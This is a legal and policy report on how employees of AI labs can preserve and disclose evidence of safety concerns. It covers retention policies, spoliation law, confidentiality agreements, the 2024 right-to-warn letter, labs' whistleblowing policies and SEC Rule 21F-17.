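# How AI lab employees can preserve evidence of safety concerns when internal records are ephemeral

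## Why can evidence of a safety concern disappear inside an AI lab?

Employees of AI developers often learn of safety problems in workplace chats and on calls, and many of those conversations leave no lasting record. An employee may later have no evidence to show a regulator, a court or the company's own board. Keeping a private copy is also risky, because employment contracts and trade-secret law restrict what staff may take home or keep. The problem drew public attention in June 2024, when current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn about the risks of their technology. US federal law and California law matter most here because several of the leading labs have their headquarters in California. This report provides general information, not legal advice.

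Suppose an evaluator, who tests AI models for dangerous behavior before release, reads a chat thread at work. In it, a manager agrees to leave a failed safety test out of the release report, which the company publishes alongside a new model. The company's chat system will delete the thread in 30 days, and the evaluator has told nobody what she read.

### How a record vanishes

Her thread will disappear because of a retention policy, a company's rule on how long it keeps each kind of record. Once an administrator sets the period, the chat system automatically deletes everyone's older messages. Companies have ordinary reasons for short periods. Searching stored messages costs money, hackers can steal them, and European and British data-protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. A 30-day limit alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone wanted to hide something.

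Ephemeral messages delete themselves after a fixed time or once the recipient has read them. On Signal, an encrypted messaging app, participants set the timer for a conversation themselves, and the messages are stored on their own phones. Once the timer runs out, there is usually no copy on a company server to search.

An unrecorded call leaves even less evidence. A calendar entry may show who attended and when, but not what they said.

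A dismissed worker can lose access to evidence before it is deleted. Employers commonly shut off a departing worker's accounts on the same day, sometimes before the dismissal meeting ends. The messages may survive on the company's servers, but the worker can no longer read them, and the deletion timer keeps running. If the company fired the evaluator on day 10, the thread would exist for 20 more days, but only the company could open it.

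### When a company must keep its records

No general rule of US law requires a company to keep every message. The duty to preserve evidence begins when a company has notice that a record is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it might be relevant to a future case. OpenAI (2026) quoted this test from *Lopez v. Kempthorne*, a Texas federal decision, in a brief accusing xAI of destroying evidence. Lawyers usually shorten the test to when litigation becomes reasonably foreseeable. In 2023, a California appeals court defined that threshold slightly more precisely in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court*, requiring that a lawsuit be probable or likely rather than a remote possibility.

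A lawyer's demand letter, a regulator's inquiry or a company's own plan to sue will normally meet the test. The company should then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to an expected lawsuit or investigation. Its lawyers list the custodians (the people whose files matter), tell them in writing what to keep, and have technical staff switch off automatic deletion on their accounts. Technical staff cannot turn off a deletion timer on a personal phone, so the company has to rely on the custodian to do it.

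The evaluator's worry triggers none of this, because her employer cannot foresee a lawsuit from a thought she has shared with no one. Even if she raised it with a colleague, the company could fairly see it as a disagreement about what belongs in a report, since nobody has been dismissed or has threatened a claim. A lawyer could argue that the company should have expected an investigation, because the manager knows about the omission, a company acts through its managers, and someone who agrees to hide a failed test from a legally required report might well expect one. That argument has some force if the report is mandatory, but much less if it is voluntary. Either way, the lawyer would probably make it long after day 30.

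Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that someone had a legal duty to preserve, so deleting the thread before any such duty exists is not spoliation. In federal lawsuits, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows sanctions for lost electronic records only if the party should have kept them because it expected litigation or was already in it, and failed to take reasonable steps to do so. Even then, a judge can't impose sanctions under the rule if the other side can get the same information elsewhere, for instance from another participant's phone.

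If losing the messages has hurt the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting both sides tell the jury about the deletion. Heavy sanctions require a finding that the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of the information in the litigation, and even gross carelessness is not enough. The judge may then presume that the lost messages were unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case by dismissal or default judgment.

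If the thread deletes on schedule and the evaluator loses her job three months later, Rule 37(e) gives her no remedy. If her lawyer had written to the company on day 10 asking it to keep the thread, and the company let it delete anyway, she would have a serious argument that the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. She would still have to prove intent to win the strongest remedies.

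Sanctions do not restore deleted messages. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued over US officials' use of Signal to discuss a military attack in Yemen, and in March 2025 it obtained an order to preserve the messages that remained. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in June, Judge James Boasberg found the group had not shown that the court could provide any remedy for messages Signal had already deleted. The case concerned federal records law, not the sanctions rule, Rule 37(e), but anyone who tries to preserve messages after they have been deleted faces the same practical difficulty.

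The duty to preserve evidence also binds employees, so an evaluator who expects to sue has to turn off automatic deletion on her own messages. In *Herzig v. Arkansas Foundation for Medical Care* (2019), two former employees suing for age discrimination moved their conversations to Signal and set them to delete automatically while the case was under way. The judge ruled that this was bad-faith spoliation.

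### OpenAI's accusation against xAI

The most detailed public account of disappearing messages at an AI lab comes from a competitor's court filing. In August 2025 X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court. The two companies, both controlled by Elon Musk, alleged that the deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone broke antitrust law. On 2 February 2026 OpenAI filed a motion alleging "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence. It alleged that xAI had told employees at every level to do business over Signal and XChat, X's messaging service, with messages set to delete after a week or less.

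OpenAI's main exhibit was a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to 25 July 2025. He said disappearing messages were the default way to communicate within the company, and that John Hering, an xAI investor, told him to follow the practice when he joined. He said he wrote to Musk about business only over Signal and XChat, that Musk set those messages to delete within a week, and that executives used shorter timers for more sensitive information. He did not recall any notice to preserve documents, though xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case. OpenAI also cited Musk's public posts praising Signal and XChat, and a 2022 ruling in which a Delaware judge thought it likely that Musk's circle had let Signal messages be deleted during the fight over his purchase of Twitter.

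This is direct evidence from someone who was in the conversations, but the witness now works for OpenAI, and not recalling a notice is weaker than swearing that none went out. He inferred from his dealings with Musk that the short timers were meant to keep messages from surviving, but a wish to leave no record for hackers or journalists would not meet the intent standard in Rule 37(e). OpenAI also dated the duty to preserve from 10 June 2024, when Apple announced the deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. That date is harder to defend, because a threat to ban devices does not show that he planned to sue. OpenAI has stronger arguments in the summer of 2025, when the plaintiffs must have been preparing their complaint, and in the litigation already pending.

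OpenAI asked the judge to treat xAI as having admitted using ephemeral messaging for matters relevant to the case. It also asked for an order requiring xAI to stop using ephemeral messaging or preserve the messages in full, and to certify that it had complied. To find out what had been lost, OpenAI requested quick discovery, including a neutral forensic inspector. It deferred the choice of heavier sanctions until after that discovery.

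xAI's side is known mainly through OpenAI's description of it. When OpenAI formally asked in November 2025 whether executives had used such tools for matters relevant to the suit, xAI first objected that the question was irrelevant. It then denied the statement on the ground that it was not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI's retort was that nobody can be aware of messages that have deleted themselves. Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, a list of the legal news service's coverage of the case up to 13 May 2026, includes neither an xAI reply to the February motion nor a ruling on it. Either may still exist on the court's docket. The accusation should be read as an allegation that no judge is publicly known to have accepted or rejected.

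The wider dispute over Musk's messages continued in late May, when OpenAI told the court that the plaintiffs had handed over 10 emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges, and nothing from Signal or XChat, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026) reported X's reply that Musk was not a plaintiff and that nobody was refusing to cooperate. Judge Mark Pittman then upheld an order to produce relevant emails from Musk's SpaceX and Tesla accounts. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* quoted his reasoning that xAI's finance chief had sent company updates to the SpaceX address, so there was reason to think Musk did xAI business there. The ruling helps anyone whose evidence is in an executive's outside account,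 if that evidence still exists. Apple later settled with xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, while the case against OpenAI continued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

### What the public knows about other labs

The clearest court finding that an AI company failed to preserve records is against Google, which owns Google DeepMind. In March 2023, in an antitrust case about Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve employees' chats. Google's system deleted many chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on, and Google had let employees under a litigation hold decide for themselves which chats to keep. The jury later heard that it could infer that the missing chats were unfavorable to Google. The case did not concern AI safety, and in 2023 Google changed its chat settings for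 employees under a hold.

There is only limited evidence about OpenAI's own staff messages. *Magistrate Judge Wang order re texts and social media Dec 3 2025* (Ona Wang, 2025) describes a November 2024 complaint from the copyright suits that authors and news publishers brought against the company. The publishers said OpenAI would not confirm that it had asked all 26 of its custodians whether they texted for work. This was the opponents' argument, and it does not show how long OpenAI keeps staff chat. Wang's better-known order to stop deleting data, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025), covered ChatGPT users' conversations, not staff messages.

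None of these cases shows how long Anthropic or Meta keeps employees' messages. An employee of either company would have to read its internal retention policy to find out.

### What a retaliation claim must prove

Missing records hurt most when an employee loses her job and sues. In a retaliation claim, an employee alleges that her employer punished her for a protected disclosure, which is a report the law protects because of its subject, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. She generally has to prove that she made such a report, that the employer knew or suspected it, that the employer then harmed her, for example by firing or demoting her, and that the report helped cause that harm.

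Statutes differ in how strongly an employee's report must be linked to the employer's action against them. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law that protects people who report fraud at public companies, and under California's general whistleblower statute, the report need only have been a contributing factor in that action. The employer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a Sarbanes-Oxley plaintiff need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

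The evaluator has no retaliation claim yet, because she has reported nothing. If she reports the omission and the company fires her, she does not have to prove that the manager broke the law, only that she reasonably believed it, and the thread is her best proof of why she did. Without it, the manager can describe the conversation as a debate over formatting. If she made her report on an unrecorded call, the company can deny knowing about it. Proving that the company fired her because of the report is even harder, since the best evidence is often what managers wrote to each other in the days before the dismissal, in chats that she may never have seen and that are deleted on the same schedule. Performance reviews usually stay in a personnel system for years, so the company's evidence for its explanation tends to last longer than hers.

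Deadlines widen the gap. A Sarbanes-Oxley complainant has 180 days to file, six times the life of the thread.

### Remembering, writing, copying, disclosing

While the thread still exists, the evaluator can respond to it in several ways, and the legal risk changes with each.

An employee breaks no rule by remembering what a lost record said, and federal courts allow a witness to describe a document whose original is gone, unless the party offering the testimony destroyed it in bad faith. But the testimony may carry little weight, because it will be the employee's word against a manager's.

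An employee who writes a note in her own words has a dated record of what she remembers. But the note may not stay private, and if it contains confidential information, her contract may cover it. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang granted the copyright plaintiffs' motion to compel production of the journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

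Copying a thread, by screenshot or export, gives an employee far better evidence but also exposes her to claims for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. Courts have excused some employees who copied company documents but not others, depending largely on what they took, how they took it, and why.

Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. An employee may be legally allowed to give a screenshot to a government agency but breach her contract by giving the same screenshot to a newspaper. An evaluator may also break her confidentiality agreement by describing an internal thread to a reporter from memory, even if she took nothing from the company, or by photographing the thread, even if she shows the photo to nobody.

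## What do confidentiality agreements forbid, and what did the right-to-warn letter ask to change?

The evaluator who read the chat thread almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, or NDA, before her first day at work. An NDA forbids an employee to disclose or keep the employer's non-public information. US technology companies often add a clause giving them ownership of what the employee creates, and many ask her to sign a second agreement when she leaves. The wording differs between companies, so she needs to read her own. In California, if she asks, an employer must give her a copy of anything she signed to get or keep the job.

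### Five common clauses

The usual clauses treat a note, a forwarded email and a photo of a screen differently, even when they contain the same facts. The table applies if the evaluator has not shown the item to anyone.

| Clause | Private note in her own words | Email forwarded to a personal account | Photo of a work screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of confidential information | Applies if the note records non-public facts | Applies | Applies |
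| Ban on use and disclosure | Probably no breach | Usually a breach | Often a breach, because she made a copy |
| Duty to return or delete | Often applies to work notes, doubtful for a diary | Applies | Applies |
| Non-disparagement | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Assignment of work product | Applies if writing it was part of her job | The company already owns the email | The company already owns what the screen shows |

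Most agreements define confidential information as almost anything non-public about the company's research, products, business or people, whether or not anyone marked it confidential. This covers the information itself, so the contract still applies if she puts the thread into her own words. A note that she raised a problem with her manager on 3 March reveals little, but adding the name of the model, the test and the score would reveal much more. The definition is also wider than that of a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. For example, a manager's decision to hide a failed test may have no value to a competitor but still be confidential under the contract.

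Under the ban on use and disclosure, an employee may use confidential information only for her job and share it only with people the company has cleared. A note kept in a drawer doesn't disclose anything, but the company could argue that she used confidential information for her own purposes by writing it. That argument is weaker if she was preparing to raise the problem at work. Forwarding an email to a personal account puts a copy on an outside provider's servers, which companies generally treat as an unauthorized transfer. A photo taken on a personal phone may upload automatically to a cloud account within minutes. Many agreements and security policies also ban copying, even if the copy is never shared.

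When an employee leaves, she must return or delete the company's material, and often sign a statement that she has done so. Many versions of this clause explicitly mention notes. If she signs while keeping a photo of company material, the company can accuse her of lying as well as breaching the agreement. But deleting the photo is risky too, because an employee who expects to sue has a duty to preserve evidence. She should see a lawyer about this conflict before she signs.

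A non-disparagement clause forbids whoever signs it from criticizing the company, even when the criticism is true and uses only public facts. It limits what they may tell other people but doesn't affect which records they may keep.

The assignment clause gives the company ownership of what an employee makes for her job, and copyright law would usually do the same without it. An evaluator's log of test failures therefore belongs to the company even if she keeps it at home. A private account of a conversation, written in the evening for her own protection, is harder for the company to claim because writing it wasn't part of her job. California bars employers from claiming inventions that an employee developed entirely on her own time and without company equipment or trade secrets, but that rule is little help here because it covers only inventions and excludes those related to the employer's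 business.

### What a company can do about a breach

An employer's quickest remedy for a breach of confidentiality is dismissal. Most US employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any lawful reason, including such a breach, without going to court. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported on three people who said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputed that and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, an employee who copies a document because of a safety concern gives her employer grounds to dismiss her without mentioning the concern.

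A company can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop disclosing information or to return it. The company normally has to show that money could not repair the harm. Many agreements have the employee concede this in advance, but judges may disregard the concession. If the contract requires private arbitration, an arbitrator can issue a similar order with much less publicity.

Meta went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, after she published a critical memoir. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the company enforced a clause in her contract and stopped her from promoting the book. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached the order. Meta responded that she had signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily and had to abide by it,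 according to a summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

Damages are harder to win, because the company must prove what the breach cost it, and a photo that nobody else has seen costs it almost nothing. Some contracts avoid this problem by setting a sum owed for each breach, but a California court can refuse to award that sum if it was unreasonable when the parties signed. Even a weak claim is expensive to defend, and an employee who has just lost her salary may settle a case she would have won.

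An AI lab employee's equity may be worth more than any damages award. It vests, meaning she has earned it, once she has stayed for an agreed period. She can't sell shares in a private company on a stock exchange, so she usually has to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organizes and controls. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this gives frontier labs unusual leverage over their staff. It adds that the AI whistleblower bills before Congress don't clearly count the loss of equity as retaliation.

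### When courts refuse to enforce silence

A court can refuse to enforce a contract term if the public interest against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying firm had promised an oil driller that it would keep the survey results secret, then told the neighbors that the well ran under their land. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because doing so would have helped conceal wrongdoing. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), another appeals court stopped a company from using settlement agreements to keep employees from talking to the federal agency that investigates discrimination.

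One of these cases involved hidden wrongdoing, and the other involved a government agency with a legal duty to investigate. The evaluator's argument would be much weaker if leaving out the failed test broke no law, and weaker still if she took the story to a newspaper. She also could not know in advance whether her argument would succeed, because a judge would weigh the interests only after the company had sued her.

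That uncertainty is useful to employers. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) think a company might fail if it tried to enforce a broad clause against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep her quiet. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the research arm of Congress, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

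California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars employers from making a job, raise or bonus depend on signing away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. Severance agreements must also preserve that right. The act covers conduct that the employee has reason to believe is unlawful, so it does not protect the disclosure of a danger that breaks no law. Legislators wrote it mainly to address harassment and discrimination, and it is unclear whether a misleading safety report would count as an unlawful act "in the workplace". Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace.

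Another California statute stops employers from forbidding employees to discuss working conditions, but it does not permit employees to disclose proprietary information. Several California courts have also struck down confidentiality clauses so broad that they kept people from working in their field. These rulings help someone changing jobs more than someone reporting a danger. Separate laws, including SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protect reports to government.

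The federal National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A confidentiality rule that discourages them from doing so can be unlawful under the Act. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer broke the law just by offering laid-off workers a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board's approach to such terms tends to change when a new president appoints new members, so it may not decide later cases the same way.

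The evaluator and her colleagues could probably discuss among themselves whether managers are pressuring them to alter test results, since that concerns their own work. The act is less likely to protect a public warning that the model is dangerous. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had attacked the quality of their station's programs in a leaflet that did not mention their labor dispute. The act also excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors, so a senior safety researcher who directs a team may have no protection. It generally does not protect one person acting only for herself.

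These laws limit what an employer may forbid an employee to say, but none gives her a general right to take documents home.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose vested equity. Bullock and Arnold note that the ban on criticism would have covered statements based entirely on public facts, so the company could not justify it as protection for secrets.

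Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that April, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo described it as about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticize the company but would not have released him from the confidentiality agreement he accepted when he joined.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within days OpenAI apologized, told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. It kept those terms where the company had also agreed not to criticize the employee.

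Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage achieved this without a court ruling. Bullock and Arnold stress that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another lab could still offer the same contract. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged reports to regulators. In July 2024, after that complaint, the company denied ever having tried to block such reports.

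Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had also used non-disparagement agreements, some of them confidential, but wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity. He said that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns.

### The letter of 4 June 2024

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public*, 11 of the 13 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent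 computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have little obligation to share what they know. Employees who could inform the public, they wrote, were bound by confidentiality agreements that let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They considered whistleblower law inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

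That fairly described California's main whistleblower statute, which protects reports of lawbreaking. Bullock and Arnold give an example close to the evaluator's situation. A company finds in testing that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits, but whether the company has broken any law is highly uncertain, so an employee who reported it could not be sure of protection.

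The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
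4. It will not retaliate against those who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most ambitious, because it would excuse a disclosure that a confidentiality agreement forbids. But the signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Until one exists, they wrote, employees should keep "their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

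The right-to-warn letter does not explain who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In companies without such a process, the signatories defended the freedom to report "concerns", but did not specify whether these include the confidential information behind them. The third principle requires the protection of trade secrets, but the fourth does not repeat that condition. If a safety test result were both risk-related and a trade secret, an evaluator could not tell from the letter whether she might publish it. The letter also leaves unclear whether a lawsuit for breach of contract would be "retaliation", a word people more often use for firing or demotion.

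None of the letter's principles protects an employee who keeps records. The fourth covers employees who share information publicly, and a company could honor it while still firing the evaluator for photographing the thread a month earlier. Her lawyer would have only a weak argument that a right to share information implies a right to keep records of it until then, because she could share what she remembers. The signatories also didn't ask companies to keep their own records for longer.

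This omission weakens the rest of the proposal. Under the fourth principle, an employee has to wait until other processes have failed, which could easily take longer than the 30 days before the evaluator's thread is deleted. Anonymous reporting also makes documents more important. A board member who receives an unsigned message cannot question the sender in person or judge her reputation, so he has to rely heavily on the documents she attaches. But a document that few people had access to may reveal who sent it.

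### The companies' replies and the case for confidentiality

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep talking to governments and civil society. It did not accept or reject the four principles. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME's request for comment. No leading lab is publicly known to have adopted all four principles.

The labs have serious reasons to want confidentiality. An outsider who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the company's safeguards. OpenAI (2026) defends its ban on revealing trade secrets by citing the technology's importance to US national security. Detailed results from a dangerous-capability test could help someone misuse the model. Competitors would like to know how a rival trains its systems, and Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly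 broad whistleblower law might let disgruntled employees give competitors technical secrets with impunity. OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information.

Companies also need candid internal debate. Transformer reported that executives fear protection for leaks would make their companies unmanageable. An engineer who expects her chat messages to appear in a newspaper will write fewer of them. If people moved their frank conversations to calls and disappearing messages, there could be less evidence than there is now.

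These arguments support a ban on publishing model weights, training methods and dangerous test details. They also give a company some reason to forbid private copies, since a thief can steal a photo from an employee's phone as easily as from a company server. They do little to justify a non-disparagement clause, because criticism based on public facts reveals no secrets. And they don't justify letting a company stop an employee from reporting to a regulator that can keep the information confidential.

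### What the labs' policies promise now

Labs have made the most progress on limiting clauses that restrict criticism, though mostly under pressure. Since October 2024, Anthropic has promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing severe risks, that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

At Google DeepMind, the issue came to a head only in November 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had resigned in October over Google's work for the Israeli government and the US military, then spoke publicly despite a lifetime non-disparagement clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of her former colleagues discussed the clause internally, and that one employee said that if it was unenforceable, it must be meant to intimidate people.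 A Google executive then told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize Google after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google has dropped the clause for new hires but has not removed it from existing contracts. *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (The A.V. Club) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

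*Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) explained that employees want the clauses removed because executives' assurances leave them unsure whether they may speak. A court might well hold Google to such an assurance if a former employee had relied on it. But she would need to prove what the executive said, and the record of it may exist only on Google's systems. British law gives workers a firmer defense in some cases, since it voids any contract term that would prevent them from making a protected disclosure.

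Two labs have published policies on anonymous reporting. Anthropic's, released in December 2025, covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go through an outside company's software to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first frontier lab to commit publicly to monitoring how well its reporting system works, but noted that Anthropic had not published its policies on other kinds of misconduct.

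OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. Staff can use an anonymous Integrity Line, and the company says it cannot read metadata that might identify them. Employees cannot verify this, so the line falls short of the "verifiably anonymous" process described in the letter. Reports go to OpenAI's compliance team, which may pass safety concerns to a board committee. The policy also confirms that staff may go to outside authorities without telling the company first, but it provides no channel to an independent organization.

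Google said in the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Employees may know little more than the public. AIWI's *AI Companies* concluded from interviews with current and former insiders that many did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking.

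Neither published policy meets the letter's request on confidential information. Anthropic's policy covers reports made inside the company. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct, and still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. Its appendix for the European Union describes a limited exception under EU law, which may protect an employee who goes public in certain circumstances, such as when the employee reasonably believes that someone might conceal or destroy the evidence if the employee reported to an authority.

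A promise in a policy is also weaker than a legal right. AIWI points out that employment contracts in US technology companies usually let employers dismiss staff at will, and that OpenAI has not made its anti-retaliation promise clearly enforceable beyond what statutes already require. It also cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, where about 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but they accounted for 95 percent of the documented retaliation cases. Internal reporting may therefore carry a higher risk, although the gap is partly because an employer can't punish someone for a report it never hears about.

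If the evaluator worked at OpenAI, the company's current policy would help her more than the 2024 version, whose AI safety category covered only breaches of law or company policy. OpenAI (2026) accepts any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm. This addresses the letter's complaint about illegality, at least for internal reports. Her choice of category would still affect the evidence. If she reports misconduct, such as an intentional breach of the company's safety rules, an investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved. If she raises a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which the policy does not treat as a formal investigation.

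OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The policy includes no promise to suspend automatic deletion when a report arrives, so her thread could disappear before the first update. She may also be unable to see what the investigators found. AIWI notes that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a report. This privilege keeps confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice out of evidence.

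Under the policy, staff should report the use of unapproved communication channels, or failure to keep records under a legal hold, as misconduct. An OpenAI employee could therefore report a manager for moving work conversations to an unapproved app. But the policy also lists "taking OpenAI's documents outside of our IT system, unless protected by law" as an example of theft. If the evaluator forwarded the thread to her personal account, OpenAI could treat that as theft unless she could name a law that protected her.

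## When do SEC rules protect giving company documents to regulators?

An OpenAI employee looking for a law that protects a forwarded thread would probably start with Rule 21F-17. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US markets in stocks and other investments, adopted it in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. The rule overrides ordinary confidentiality agreements, but only for communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law.

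### What the rule forbids

*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, an SEC rule in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), begins, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with" SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a communication counts as impeding it. If a company lawyer warned the evaluator that her NDA barred her from contacting the SEC about securities fraud, the warning would break the rule even if the company never sued.

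The rule's "no person" covers private companies and individual managers, and the "individual" it protects need not be an employee. The violation only has to be "possible", so the evaluator doesn't have to be right, but she does have to contact the SEC's own staff. The rule doesn't cover talking to a reporter, a safety nonprofit or the company's board. Once an employee has approached the SEC, a second paragraph of the rule lets SEC staff talk to her without asking the company's lawyers for permission.

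Only the SEC can bring a case under the rule. It can fine a company and order it to stop violating the rule, but it cannot give a fired employee her job back. But if the company sued the evaluator for breach of contract, she could cite the rule as a reason not to enforce the contract. This argument is stronger than a general appeal to the public interest because a federal regulation already forbids the company from enforcing the contract in this way.

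### When the wording alone is a violation

The SEC treats a restrictive clause as an "action" that can impede whistleblowers, even if the company never enforces it. Its first case over such a clause, in 2015, was against KBR, an engineering and defense contractor. KBR made employees interviewed in internal investigations sign a statement that it could discipline or fire them for discussing the interview without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced, but KBR still paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower.

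| Company and year | Who signed | What the clause did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Employees in internal investigations | Required the lawyers' approval to discuss an interview | $130,000 |
| Monolith Resources, 2023 | Departing employees | Waived any whistleblower award | $225,000 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | Clients receiving a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 | Let them answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves | $18 million |
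| Foot Locker, 2026 | About 148 departing employees | Waived any whistleblower award | $148,000 |

Monolith, a Nebraska energy and technology company, is the closest match to a private AI lab. It had fewer than 250 employees and no publicly traded shares. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that the SEC found no evidence that Monolith's agreements had discouraged anyone from reporting. CFO Dive quoted SEC regional director Jason Burt as warning that "both private and public companies" had to comply.

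Three weeks after the Monolith case, the SEC fined D. E. Shaw, a privately owned investment firm, $10 million. The firm had required new employees to promise not to disclose confidential information to anyone outside it, with no exception for the SEC. The evaluator may well have signed a similar agreement on her first day. If hers does contain an exception for reports to government agencies, she should keep a copy, because that exception is the simplest answer to a claim that reporting to the SEC breached her contract.

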